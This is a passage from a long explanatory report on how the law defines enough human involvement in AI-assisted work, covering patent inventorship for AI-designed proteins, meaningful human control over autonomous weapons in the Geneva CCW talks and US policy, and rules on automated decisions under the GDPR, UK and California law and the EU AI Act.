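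This makes the scientist's tests look much like the NIH's. They may have been difficult and indispensable, but they confirmed a design that already existed. The AZT tests counted in favour of Burroughs Wellcome because its scientists had supplied the idea. According to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries March 18, 2026* (2026), the patent board refused to credit the inventors named on patents owned by a company called Implicit with another man's work, because they had not shown that they conceived the invention and communicated it to him. The scientist gave the model a target, not a sequence, so it is hard to say that the model was carrying out her idea.

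Nobody could have known which 11 designs would bind until she tested them, so she might rely on the doctrine of simultaneous conception and reduction to practice, which applies when an inventor can establish conception only through a successful experiment. The USPTO's 2024 guidance expressly allowed that the doctrine could apply to AI output.

But the court in *Burroughs Wellcome* read the doctrine narrowly. Under its reading, conception is delayed if the idea is incomplete or if failed experiments force the inventor to keep changing it, but an unpredictable field is not enough by itself. The sequence of the protein that worked was on the list from the start, and the failure of the other 89 did not change it. *The Doctrine of Simultaneous Conception and Reduction to Practice*, a law journal article, argues for abandoning the doctrine.

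The success rate may still matter. If the model had listed a million sequences and only 11 had bound, few people would say the list contained a million settled solutions, and finding the 11 would look like the real discovery. This argument is weaker with 11 out of 100. If all 100 had worked, the tests would only have confirmed the model's predictions. As these models improve, a scientist will be less able to base her claim to the invention on testing their output.

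Cooley advises companies that use AI to find antibodies, which are also binding proteins, that selecting, rejecting, modifying and prioritising sequences are all acts of conception. It also warns that challengers may say the inventors "merely selected or validated AI outputs". These acts should not count equally. If a scientist studies how a binder fits its target, changes four of its amino acids and claims the altered protein, she knows the whole sequence and supplied part of it herself. Almost anyone with the same test results would make the same choice as a scientist who only takes the design with the highest score.

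If she was the first to realise that blocking a particular spot on the target would treat the disease, she could also try to claim a treatment that uses any protein that binds to that spot. But Cooley notes that broad claims to antibodies are vulnerable if the patent describes too few examples. So she might clearly be the inventor of a claim that is too broad to be valid, while it is doubtful whether she invented what a narrow, otherwise sound claim would cover.

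The AZT patents suggest a better option. Burroughs Wellcome's scientists did not need to have invented AZT to patent its use against AIDS. The scientist could similarly claim a method of treating the disease with one of her 11 proteins. A challenger would reply that AZT's structure was already well known, whereas this protein was new and had to be conceived as part of the invention. Her position would still be stronger than if she claimed the protein alone, because the medical idea behind the treatment was hers, even though the model supplied the molecule.

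### What examiners check

A patent examiner probably wouldn't ask the scientist any of these questions, because the USPTO presumes that the named inventors are the true ones. It presumed the same in 2024, but it also told examiners to evaluate the file and any outside evidence carefully, and to reject any claim to which no person had contributed significantly. Examiners with a reasonable basis for doubt could require more information, though the USPTO said that applicants would rarely need to submit information about inventorship.

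The 2025 guidance tells examiners to reject all the claims in an application that names an AI system as an inventor. It also bars the USPTO from accepting a claim to the earlier filing date of a foreign application whose only named inventor is an AI tool. Examiners can check both points by reading the names, but the guidance gives them no procedure for determining whether a named human conceived the invention. A separate regulation still gives them a general power to request information, but they need some reason to use it. The application is unlikely to provide one, since Cooley advises companies not to write that an AI tool "designed" or "conceived" the invention.

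Competitors have a stronger motive to investigate. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody, says that defendants in patent cases may often argue that an invention had no human inventor. Records of prompts could become evidence. Barnes & Thornburg's *AI and Patentability* predicts that this argument will arise especially with AI agents, which need less human input. Gatto (2025) warns that courts may strike down some patents the USPTO grants under its new guidance, which does not bind judges.

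A Federal Circuit ruling of April 2026 has added to lawyers' concern, although it did not involve AI. Fortress Iron, a fencing company, had left a co-inventor named Huang off two patents and could not find Huang when it tried to correct them. The court held that Fortress could not correct the patents without giving Huang notice and a chance to be heard. It rejected the company's argument, reported in IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court's View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026), that Huang did not need notice because Huang could only benefit from being added. Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries April 8, 2026* (2026) explains that the law requires a patent to list every inventor. Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026) quotes Judge Lourie as writing that a patent with the wrong inventors that nobody can correct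 "is invalid".

Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) applies the ruling to AI, noting that nobody can name an AI system as an inventor even if it makes a patentable contribution. According to 商傳媒, Nixon Peabody's alert warns that a single claim without a human inventor could be a "poison pill" for the whole patent. The ruling does not establish this, because Fortress had omitted a person whom the law required it to list, and the law does not require anyone to list a model. If a human conceived everything in the claims, no name is missing, even if AI helped. Adding a name cannot correct a claim that no human conceived, but courts have yet to decide whether the patent's other claims would also be invalid.

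The alert recommends keeping prompts that show AI was only carrying out a person's instructions, such as one that supplies genetic data from particular cancer patients and tells the system to find genes that meet specific conditions. A vague request to find every possible therapy in cancer data would need to be backed by evidence of creative selection or testing afterwards. The advice is sensible, but even the precise prompt does not name the gene. That prompt would have been good evidence of a significant contribution under the 2024 guidance, but it is weaker evidence that the person had conceived an invention that depends on that gene.

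By mid-November 2026, judges had not addressed the USPTO's new approach. For now, someone who reads a complete design produced by an AI model and signs as its inventor will probably not be rejected by the examiner over inventorship. Whether that person conceived the invention may never be decided unless the patent becomes valuable enough for a competitor to challenge.

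## Weapons: human judgement and control over force

Copyright and patent law have tests for how much human involvement is enough, which courts and government offices have applied to particular pictures and inventions, but the law of armed conflict has no agreed test for autonomous weapon systems. Campaigners, the US Defense Department and diplomats in Geneva have each proposed wording for one. Much of their disagreement is about whether a person must control the weapon or only use good judgement in deciding to use it.

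### The origin of "meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty provision on reviewing new weapons. In a 2013 paper on British policy, the group called for such control over individual attacks. It reasoned from two cases it expected nearly everyone to reject. In one, a machine applies force without any human control. In the other, a person presses a "fire" button whenever a computer signals, without understanding what is happening. The word "meaningful" excludes the second case but leaves open how much more involvement than pressing the button is enough.

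Article 36 and its collaborators later listed the requirements for control: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and someone who is accountable. Philosophers have since proposed their own conditions, called tracking and tracing.

The phrase reached diplomats quickly. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed in 2013 to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons, which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The CCW is a treaty whose 128 member states add protocols on particular weapons, such as lasers designed to blind. Many delegations adopted the phrase at the first meeting, partly because states with very different ideas about control could all support it. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has continued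 the talks since 2017.

No weapons treaty contains the phrase "meaningful human control", and states disagree about whether the existing rules imply such a requirement. The International Committee of the Red Cross still presents this control as something states have to secure, and its *Autonomous weapons* (November 2026) warned governments to act now to preserve it.

### The American standard

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

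The directive does not define "appropriate". The United States told the Geneva group in 2018 that no single level of judgement suits every situation, and that judgement over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon that then finds its own targets.

The directive has some firmer requirements. An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt from this approval, and the department can waive it in an emergency. The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. Because it is department policy, the department can change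 it without the agreement of Congress or another country.

President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update its policy within 90 days, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), a South Korean broadcaster's summary of a Washington Post investigation. The new version had not appeared by late September. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

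In Geneva, the United States has preferred "good faith human judgement and care" to any wording about control. "Good faith" and "care" describe how a person behaves when deciding to attack, so a careful, honest officer could meet that standard with a weapon nobody can call back. "Control" also describes the person's relationship to the weapon, which means an officer who behaves well can still lack it. The American wording has the advantage of resembling existing law, which judges commanders by what they reasonably believed at the time, but it gives little guidance on which weapons a careful officer should refuse to use.

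### The draft of December 2025

In 2023, the CCW's members asked the expert group to write, by consensus, the elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, put forward a draft and revised it repeatedly. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" are needed for these weapons to comply with international law.

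Delegations debated what the phrase meant at the group's September 2025 session, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025), by Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks. Pakistan defined its two halves separately, as summarised in an article in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (Oh Se-jin, *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나*, 2026). In Pakistan's definition, human judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and whether those in charge have taken every feasible step to reduce it. Human control means being able to put those judgements into effect by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its target or method. Setting a weapon's operating limits also counts as control.

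The December draft turns judgement and control into practical measures of three kinds:

- People must understand how the system behaves. Those responsible for using it have to be able to anticipate its effects adequately, and states should test it in realistic simulations and train its operators. The draft would prohibit using a weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.
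- People must set limits on the operation, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can carry out by itself. The weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly without a person, for example by learning during the operation.
- People must be able to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" the weapon must be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

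Because the last measure uses "and/or", a munition that nobody can recall would satisfy it by destroying itself after an hour. The draft therefore did not require that a person be able to intervene during an attack. It relied mainly on what people know and decide beforehand.

The draft sets no numerical limits on time or area, such as two hours or ten square kilometres, because a limit that is safe in the open ocean could be reckless in a town. The words "context-appropriate" allow for such differences, but they also leave each state to judge its own operations. Most of the measures are worded as things states "should" do. The draft's opening lines add that its wording was provisional and that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

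### The text adopted on 4 September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the last day of its mandate, an achievement given that the same governments had argued over the subject for more than a decade. But Oh compared the published version with a draft from June 2026 and found that many safeguards were missing, most of which had also been in the December draft.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted text |
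|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No such prohibition |
| Limits on the operation | Target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Target types, duration, area and scale, but not number of engagements |
| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | Not without human intervention, if significant | No such rule |
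| Switching off | Timely deactivation, or self-destruction or similar | Ability to stop or neutralise the weapon where feasible |
| Significant modifications to a weapon | A further review | No such rule |
| Weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer them | No such rule |

Despite the missing clauses, the adopted text keeps several measures for human control. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that states are to operate these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, appropriately limit each operation, and guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's judgement. The text also repeats that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

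The adopted report does not contain the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" or "explainable". Participants at an informal meeting about the December draft had complained, according to Reaching Critical Will, that earlier wording on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing. The chair's July 2026 draft required all four qualities, which the ICRC welcomed in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

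Russia, India and Israel said in the September session that it was unclear what terms such as "explainable" and "traceable" meant. A representative of the University of Nottingham responded with definitions from AI and robotics, which define predictability as the ability to reliably anticipate a weapon's behaviour under foreseeable conditions of use. Turkey objected that absolute predictability is unrealistic for a system that learns, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for that. The objection about vagueness was reasonable, but the group removed the words when it could have adopted definitions for them.

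### Who removed what, and why

Yu relays a Washington Post account, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text in a closed meeting during the last 15 hours of the talks. Each side had about ten legal experts, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. Neither government responded to the newspaper. Some public evidence supports the account. At a preparatory meeting a week later, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

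The newspaper also reports that the negotiators removed a requirement for human review before attacks on targets selected by AI. The corresponding passage in the December draft was looser than this description suggests. It required a person to assess the legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions, but did not require approval of each target.

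The United States and Israel gave conflicting reasons for leaving out the prohibition on unforeseeable effects. The United States said the clause was redundant because another clause already required states to use these weapons lawfully. Israel said the law requires only a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, and does not require states to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. The clause would be redundant only if existing law already prohibited the same attacks, and on Israel's reading it does not, so the clause would have added a new obligation.

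Austria replied that the clause had been in the text for a long time without objection and fully reflected existing law. Austria has a good case, because Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks using weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires, and the ICRC regards the clause as an application of that rule to autonomous weapons. Removing the clause from a non-binding text does not legalise such attacks, but it does mean states have not agreed on how the rule applies when a weapon chooses its own targets.

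The delegations also argued about whether to write "control and human judgement" or "human judgement and control". In the first version, "human" describes only the judgement, so a government could argue that a weapon's own software provides the control. Portugal and Pakistan wanted the second version, and Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, similarly recommended tying "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Another delegation, in a United Nations transcript, argued that the concept of human control was necessary to establish who is legally responsible if the use of an autonomous weapon results in a war crime.

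The adopted order is weaker, but it probably makes little difference by itself. The text still requires a responsible human chain of command, and a government that let software exercise all the control would struggle to comply with the other measures. Losing the clauses on foreseeable effects and on changes to the mission matters more, because those clauses described what a person had to be able to know and restrict.

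Turkey also interpreted the text narrowly before joining the consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegation said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Other states do not have to accept this interpretation, but it shows that a government could support the text without accepting any duty it did not think it already had.

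### What each side wants

Russia accepts that human control is important and told the preparatory meeting that it helps to ensure compliance with the law, but that states should choose its "specific forms and methods" themselves. It sees no need for new restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. But if every state may decide for itself what control means, nobody can use the requirement to show that a state has too little of it.

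China has taken a position between the treaty's supporters and its opponents. In 2022 it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, act without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, almost none would be banned, and a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch. China welcomed the September report and has called for a further mandate acceptable to everyone.

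Beyond a general requirement of control, the ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects a user cannot adequately predict. It would limit the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because their status does not change as an ordinary bus's can. A bus carrying soldiers is a military objective, but it may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon strikes. The December draft restricted use to "military objects", which the ICRC counts among the earlier versions of its proposed restriction, but the July draft no longer included this limit.

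The ICRC makes a similar argument against targeting people. Soldiers can surrender or be wounded at any moment, and it finds it difficult to imagine realistic fighting in which a weapon would reliably spare them. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons.

An opponent of these bans could reply that human soldiers also shoot people who are trying to surrender, and that a better sensor might make fewer mistakes. This is a serious argument, but it depends on how well a particular weapon performs in realistic conditions. Someone who makes it cannot easily also oppose a requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable, because without that requirement an army need not show that its weapon performs better.

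Campaigners largely share the ICRC's aims. After the September session, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the final report did not reflect all the progress states had made, but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The decision of November 2026

The CCW's members did not start those negotiations. On 21 November, at the end of a review conference in Geneva, they endorsed the September text and gave the expert group two more years to write an international instrument. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they left open whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The group is to make a recommendation on this in its 2028 report.

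The United States had proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It had argued that governments could put such a document into effect immediately and revise it as technology changed. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked for a draft protocol within a year. The group will meet for ten days a year, as the United States wanted, but will report sooner than the United States proposed.

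Most governments would have gone further. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. But the CCW works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

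Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on negotiations. Both reactions are reasonable. The group previously had to write elements of an instrument and now has to write the instrument itself, but it could finish in 2028 with another non-binding text. Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that join it, and the states with the most advanced weapons might stay out.

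### Direct control and control in advance

The oldest disagreement in these talks is over whether a person must control a weapon directly or can do so in advance. Direct control means approving each strike, or at least watching the weapon and being able to stop it. Control in advance means studying the area, setting limits and then leaving the weapon to operate within them.

Supporters of control in advance point out that armies have always relied on it. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, so the gunner's judgement about the target has to hold until it lands. The legality of the decision to fire depends on what the gunner knew at the time. Direct control may also be impossible if an enemy jams the radio link or an attack arrives too fast for a person to react. A tired operator watching twenty screens may have less control over a weapon than an officer who spent an hour choosing the right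 limits for it.

However, a shell lands within minutes on a place the gunner chose, whereas an autonomous weapon may strike hours later, at an object its user has never seen. The Geneva text treats this difference as the important one, and excludes a weapon from its definition of autonomous weapons when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific targets and the timing. The chair explained that this exclusion also applies when they choose a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a category, such as tanks, and the system decides which tanks to attack, the weapon is autonomous even though people set its limits.

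The duty to call off an unlawful attack applies only once the illegality becomes apparent, so a commander could avoid the duty by not monitoring the attack. Additional Protocol I's separate duty to take constant care to spare civilians counts against this reading, but states have not agreed on how much monitoring it requires.

The better view is that a person can exercise enough control in advance if the facts behind their judgement will probably stay true until the weapon has finished operating. Limits on time, area and targets make this more likely. Where such limits are not enough, someone has to watch and be able to intervene. This test also makes "context-appropriate" more definite, because how long a judgement stays reliable depends on what is likely to change in the area.

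On this view, people do not need to approve every strike, but good intentions and care at the moment of launch are not enough. The ICRC takes a similar position, but would also ban some weapons regardless of the limits their users set. The American directive, which has rules on time and area, is closer to this view than the American wording in Geneva is.

### A ship's missile defence

Many warships carry an automatic gun, such as the American Phalanx, to shoot down missiles in the last few kilometres of their flight. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers six kilometres in twenty seconds. The crew can switch the gun to automatic, and it then uses its radar to find and track fast objects approaching the ship, and fires at them.

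The gun is probably an autonomous weapon under the Geneva text, because it can select and hit an aircraft with people on board. The chair said a system's capability matters, not the purpose it was designed for. The directive also treats such guns as autonomous weapons, but exempts them from senior approval when they defend a crewed ship, under operator supervision, against attacks that leave little time to respond.

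The captain has no time to judge each missile, but can make the important judgements before switching the gun to automatic: whether an attack is likely, whether friendly or civilian aircraft could come close, and whether the gun's settings would distinguish them from a missile. The targets are military by nature, the area is small and moves with the ship, and the crew is present throughout. The off switch is of little use once the gun starts firing at a missile, but it lets the crew end automatic mode as soon as an airliner approaches.

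So the gun can satisfy every serious version of the test except a demand that a person approve each shot, which would leave the ship undefended. Accidents can still happen. During a 1996 exercise, a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, though both crew members survived. Safe use depended on conditions around the ship that were not met, and the gun's design could not make up for that.

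### A munition that waits for hours

A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose a commander sends one to search 100 square kilometres for up to six hours. Whether she has enough control depends largely on what she tells it to look for.

If the weapon targets the signal of a particular air-defence radar, she may be able to make a sound judgement before launch. The radar is military by nature and will still be military in six hours. She has to check that no civilian radar in the area sends out a similar signal and that people are unlikely to gather near the real one. The second check becomes less reliable with time, so she might still need a shorter search or a live video feed.

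If the munition targets any lorry that looks military, her position is much worse. Suppose civilian lorries that it would misidentify as military enter the area on average once every twenty hours. If they arrive at random, the chance that at least one appears during a search of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/20), which is under 1% for a ten-minute search but about 26% for six hours. Doubling the area would roughly double the rate of arrivals if traffic is evenly spread, and raise the six-hour figure to about 45%. The numbers are invented, but they show why the December draft listed duration and area together, since a user can compensate for a larger area with a shorter search.

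These figures are the chance that a confusing lorry appears, not that the munition strikes it. The munition may find its real target first or classify the lorry correctly, but it may also make mistakes its user would not expect. Oh gives the example of an AI weapon that has learned to attack military lorries covered in snow and then attacks a civilian lorry under a white sheet. Restricting the munition to objects that are military by nature would not prevent this, because that restriction deals with objects whose status changes, and this lorry was civilian all along but misidentified. Only testing and an understanding of how the system recognises its targets can reduce that risk, and the missing words on predictability and reliability dealt with this.

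The three standards treat the lorry search differently. Under the December draft, the commander could not launch it if she was unable to anticipate its effects adequately. Under the September text, she needs "appropriate" limits on duration and area, and her own government decides whether six hours is appropriate. Under the directive, the munition must stay within the time and area she intended, which it does if she intended six hours and 100 square kilometres. This rule does not stop a careless commander from intending too long a search or too large an area, though her superiors may still find that she did not exercise an appropriate level of judgement.

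A live video feed and the power to abort would improve her control under any of these standards. But if an enemy might jam the link, she should not rely on it when deciding whether to launch. A munition is safer if its designers have made sure that it comes down harmlessly, rather than carrying on, when it loses contact.

### A nominal press of a button

Suppose a system picks a target every fifteen seconds and fires only when an operator presses a button. For each target, the operator sees a map reference and a percentage. In an hour, she approves all 240. Targeting software like that used in the Iran war has made similar arrangements a practical concern.

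In Pakistan's terms, the operator has a form of control, because no strike happens without her, but she exercises no judgement, because she cannot tell from a map reference whether a target is lawful. Her involvement is nominal, and her case closely resembles the one Article 36 used in 2013 to explain why control must be "meaningful".

The Geneva text may not cover this system. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system", and pressing the button is arguably an intervention. If the software could also fire without the button, the text would probably cover the system, because the definition depends on what a system can do. A manufacturer could therefore take the weapon outside the definition by removing that capability, without giving the operator any more information or time. The measures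 against automation bias might then not apply, even though the operator badly needs them.

The American directive is better on this point, at least in its wording. It treats the system as semi-autonomous if the operator selects the targets, and it requires appropriate levels of human judgement over semi-autonomous weapons too. An operator who approves a target every fifteen seconds without seeing it would probably fail any sensible reading of that standard, but the Defense Department decides which reading to use.

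The general law, including the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets, applies whatever the system is called. A commander who gave an operator fifteen seconds and a map reference to check each target, when a minute and a drone image were available, has probably broken that duty. The operator's pressing the button does not fulfil the commander's duty.

### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

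Much of what a user needs to know about a weapon must come from earlier testing. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which gave the campaign group its name, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer of the loitering munition would ask how often it confuses civilian lorries with military ones, in what terrain and weather, and whether a commander could know this before launch.

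The review can rule out weapons that no one could use lawfully and attach conditions to others, such as no use near towns. It cannot establish that a particular attack is lawful, because the reviewer does not know who will be in the area at the time. States also conduct these reviews themselves and seldom publish the results. The United States and Turkey have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Turkey said in September that it would conduct the reviews mentioned in the Geneva text only according to its own obligations.

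Software updates make weapons harder to review because they can change which objects a weapon recognises without changing its appearance. The December draft called for a review of any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The September text no longer includes that clause, so a state can more easily treat an updated munition as already approved, though the ordinary duty to review new weapons may still apply if the change is large enough.

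It can also be unclear what to review. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis by Aurel Sari, notes that earlier drafts described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components, whereas the adopted text refers to components "operating together". In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the nearest weapon may fire, so the combination can change from one attack to the next. Sari suggests that sensors and software that are not weapons might need a legal review just because they could contribute to an autonomous attack. Even if every part were reviewed, a commander would still not know how an untested combination would behave.

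## Statutes that define human involvement in automated decisions

Office staff who confirm software's recommendations about loans, jobs and benefits play a similar role to an operator who approves a strike every fifteen seconds. Legislators and regulators have written tests for how much human involvement is enough in these office decisions, and the tests come closer to defining oversight than anything in copyright or patent law. Rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California protect people from decisions that no person was properly involved in. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires companies to ensure that people can oversee certain AI systems, though it does not apply yet.

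### The European rule and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use information about people, has applied since 2018. Article 22, which Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* reproduces, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

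The GDPR does not define "solely" in its rule on decisions based solely on automated processing. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as automated if it happens "without human intervention". Under a literal reading of that phrase, a single click by an employee would be enough to escape the rule. European regulators have rejected that reading in their guidance. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, summarised their position in 2019, saying that reviewers must weigh up a recommendation and not "routinely" apply it, and that they need the "authority and competence" to go against it.

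In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a different way around the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells this score to lenders. A lender refused OQ a loan, and OQ asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but would not say how it weighted the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

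The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, OQ would have had no recourse, because the lender could not explain the score and the rule would not have covered the agency that could. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges relied on the German court's statement that lenders refused almost everyone with an inadequate score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects even people who have never objected.

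After SCHUFA, what determines the result matters more than who formally makes the decision. But the court did not say how much a lender must rely on a score to draw on it "strongly". A lender that refuses 99% of low scorers is clearly covered, while one that refuses two-thirds of them after looking at their accounts may not be.

The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as a permission with conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that human intervention would become a formality. EU governments' first compromise text appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments settled their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so Article 22 remains unchanged.

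### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and replaced its Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone or predict what they will do. The Act does not say what makes involvement meaningful, but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying arrangements that do or do not count.

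The same section of the Act has a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Decisions that an officer could change but never does would therefore not count as entirely automated. Parliament used different words for everyone else, which suggests that an opportunity to intervene is not enough for a bank or an employer.

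The Act also made automated decisions easier to justify. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance* describes a move from prohibiting these decisions, with exceptions, to giving people a right to challenge them, with safeguards. Organisations can now make most significant decisions without human involvement, as long as they tell the people affected, listen to them, and let them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

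According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), for human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, consider the data behind the decision, and have the authority and discretion to change it. The review has to happen for every decision before it takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of the reviewer's part. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unreviewed. Designing the system does not count either, because it happens before anyone applies for a decision.

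This guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI, which courts will have to take into account. Until then, the law depends mostly on the phrase "no meaningful human involvement", which a court could read more generously than the ICO does.

### Knowledge, review and authority in California

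California put its test into the regulations themselves. They cover technology that uses personal information and computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace" it, as the state's privacy agency confirms in the CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*. A decision falls outside this definition if there is human involvement, which has three parts according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*:

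- The person knows how to interpret the technology's output.
- They review and analyse the output and weigh it with other information.
- They have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

An earlier version, the CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which included using the technology's output as a key factor. Like the SCHUFA ruling, that version could have covered a company even if an employee made the decision. The agency dropped the phrase, so a company is now not covered if it shows that its employee satisfies the three-part test, however much weight the employee gives to the score.

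According to the National Law Review, the work will probably fall on fairly senior staff, since junior employees seldom have authority to change decisions. The regulations use a similar standard for appeals. Mondaq's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* explains that a company can avoid some of its obligations by letting people appeal to a reviewer who understands the output and can change the decision. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

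### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that assess whether people are creditworthy. Under Article 14, the company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
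- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 in turn requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article generally requires anyone to check individual decisions. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must usually separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

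None of this applies yet in December 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists by name, such as credit assessment and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The regulation also weakened a general duty on AI literacy, so companies must take measures to support their staff's learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

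| | GDPR | United Kingdom | California | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | A reviewer, not further defined | A trained and qualified reviewer | The person making the decision | People assigned to oversee the system |
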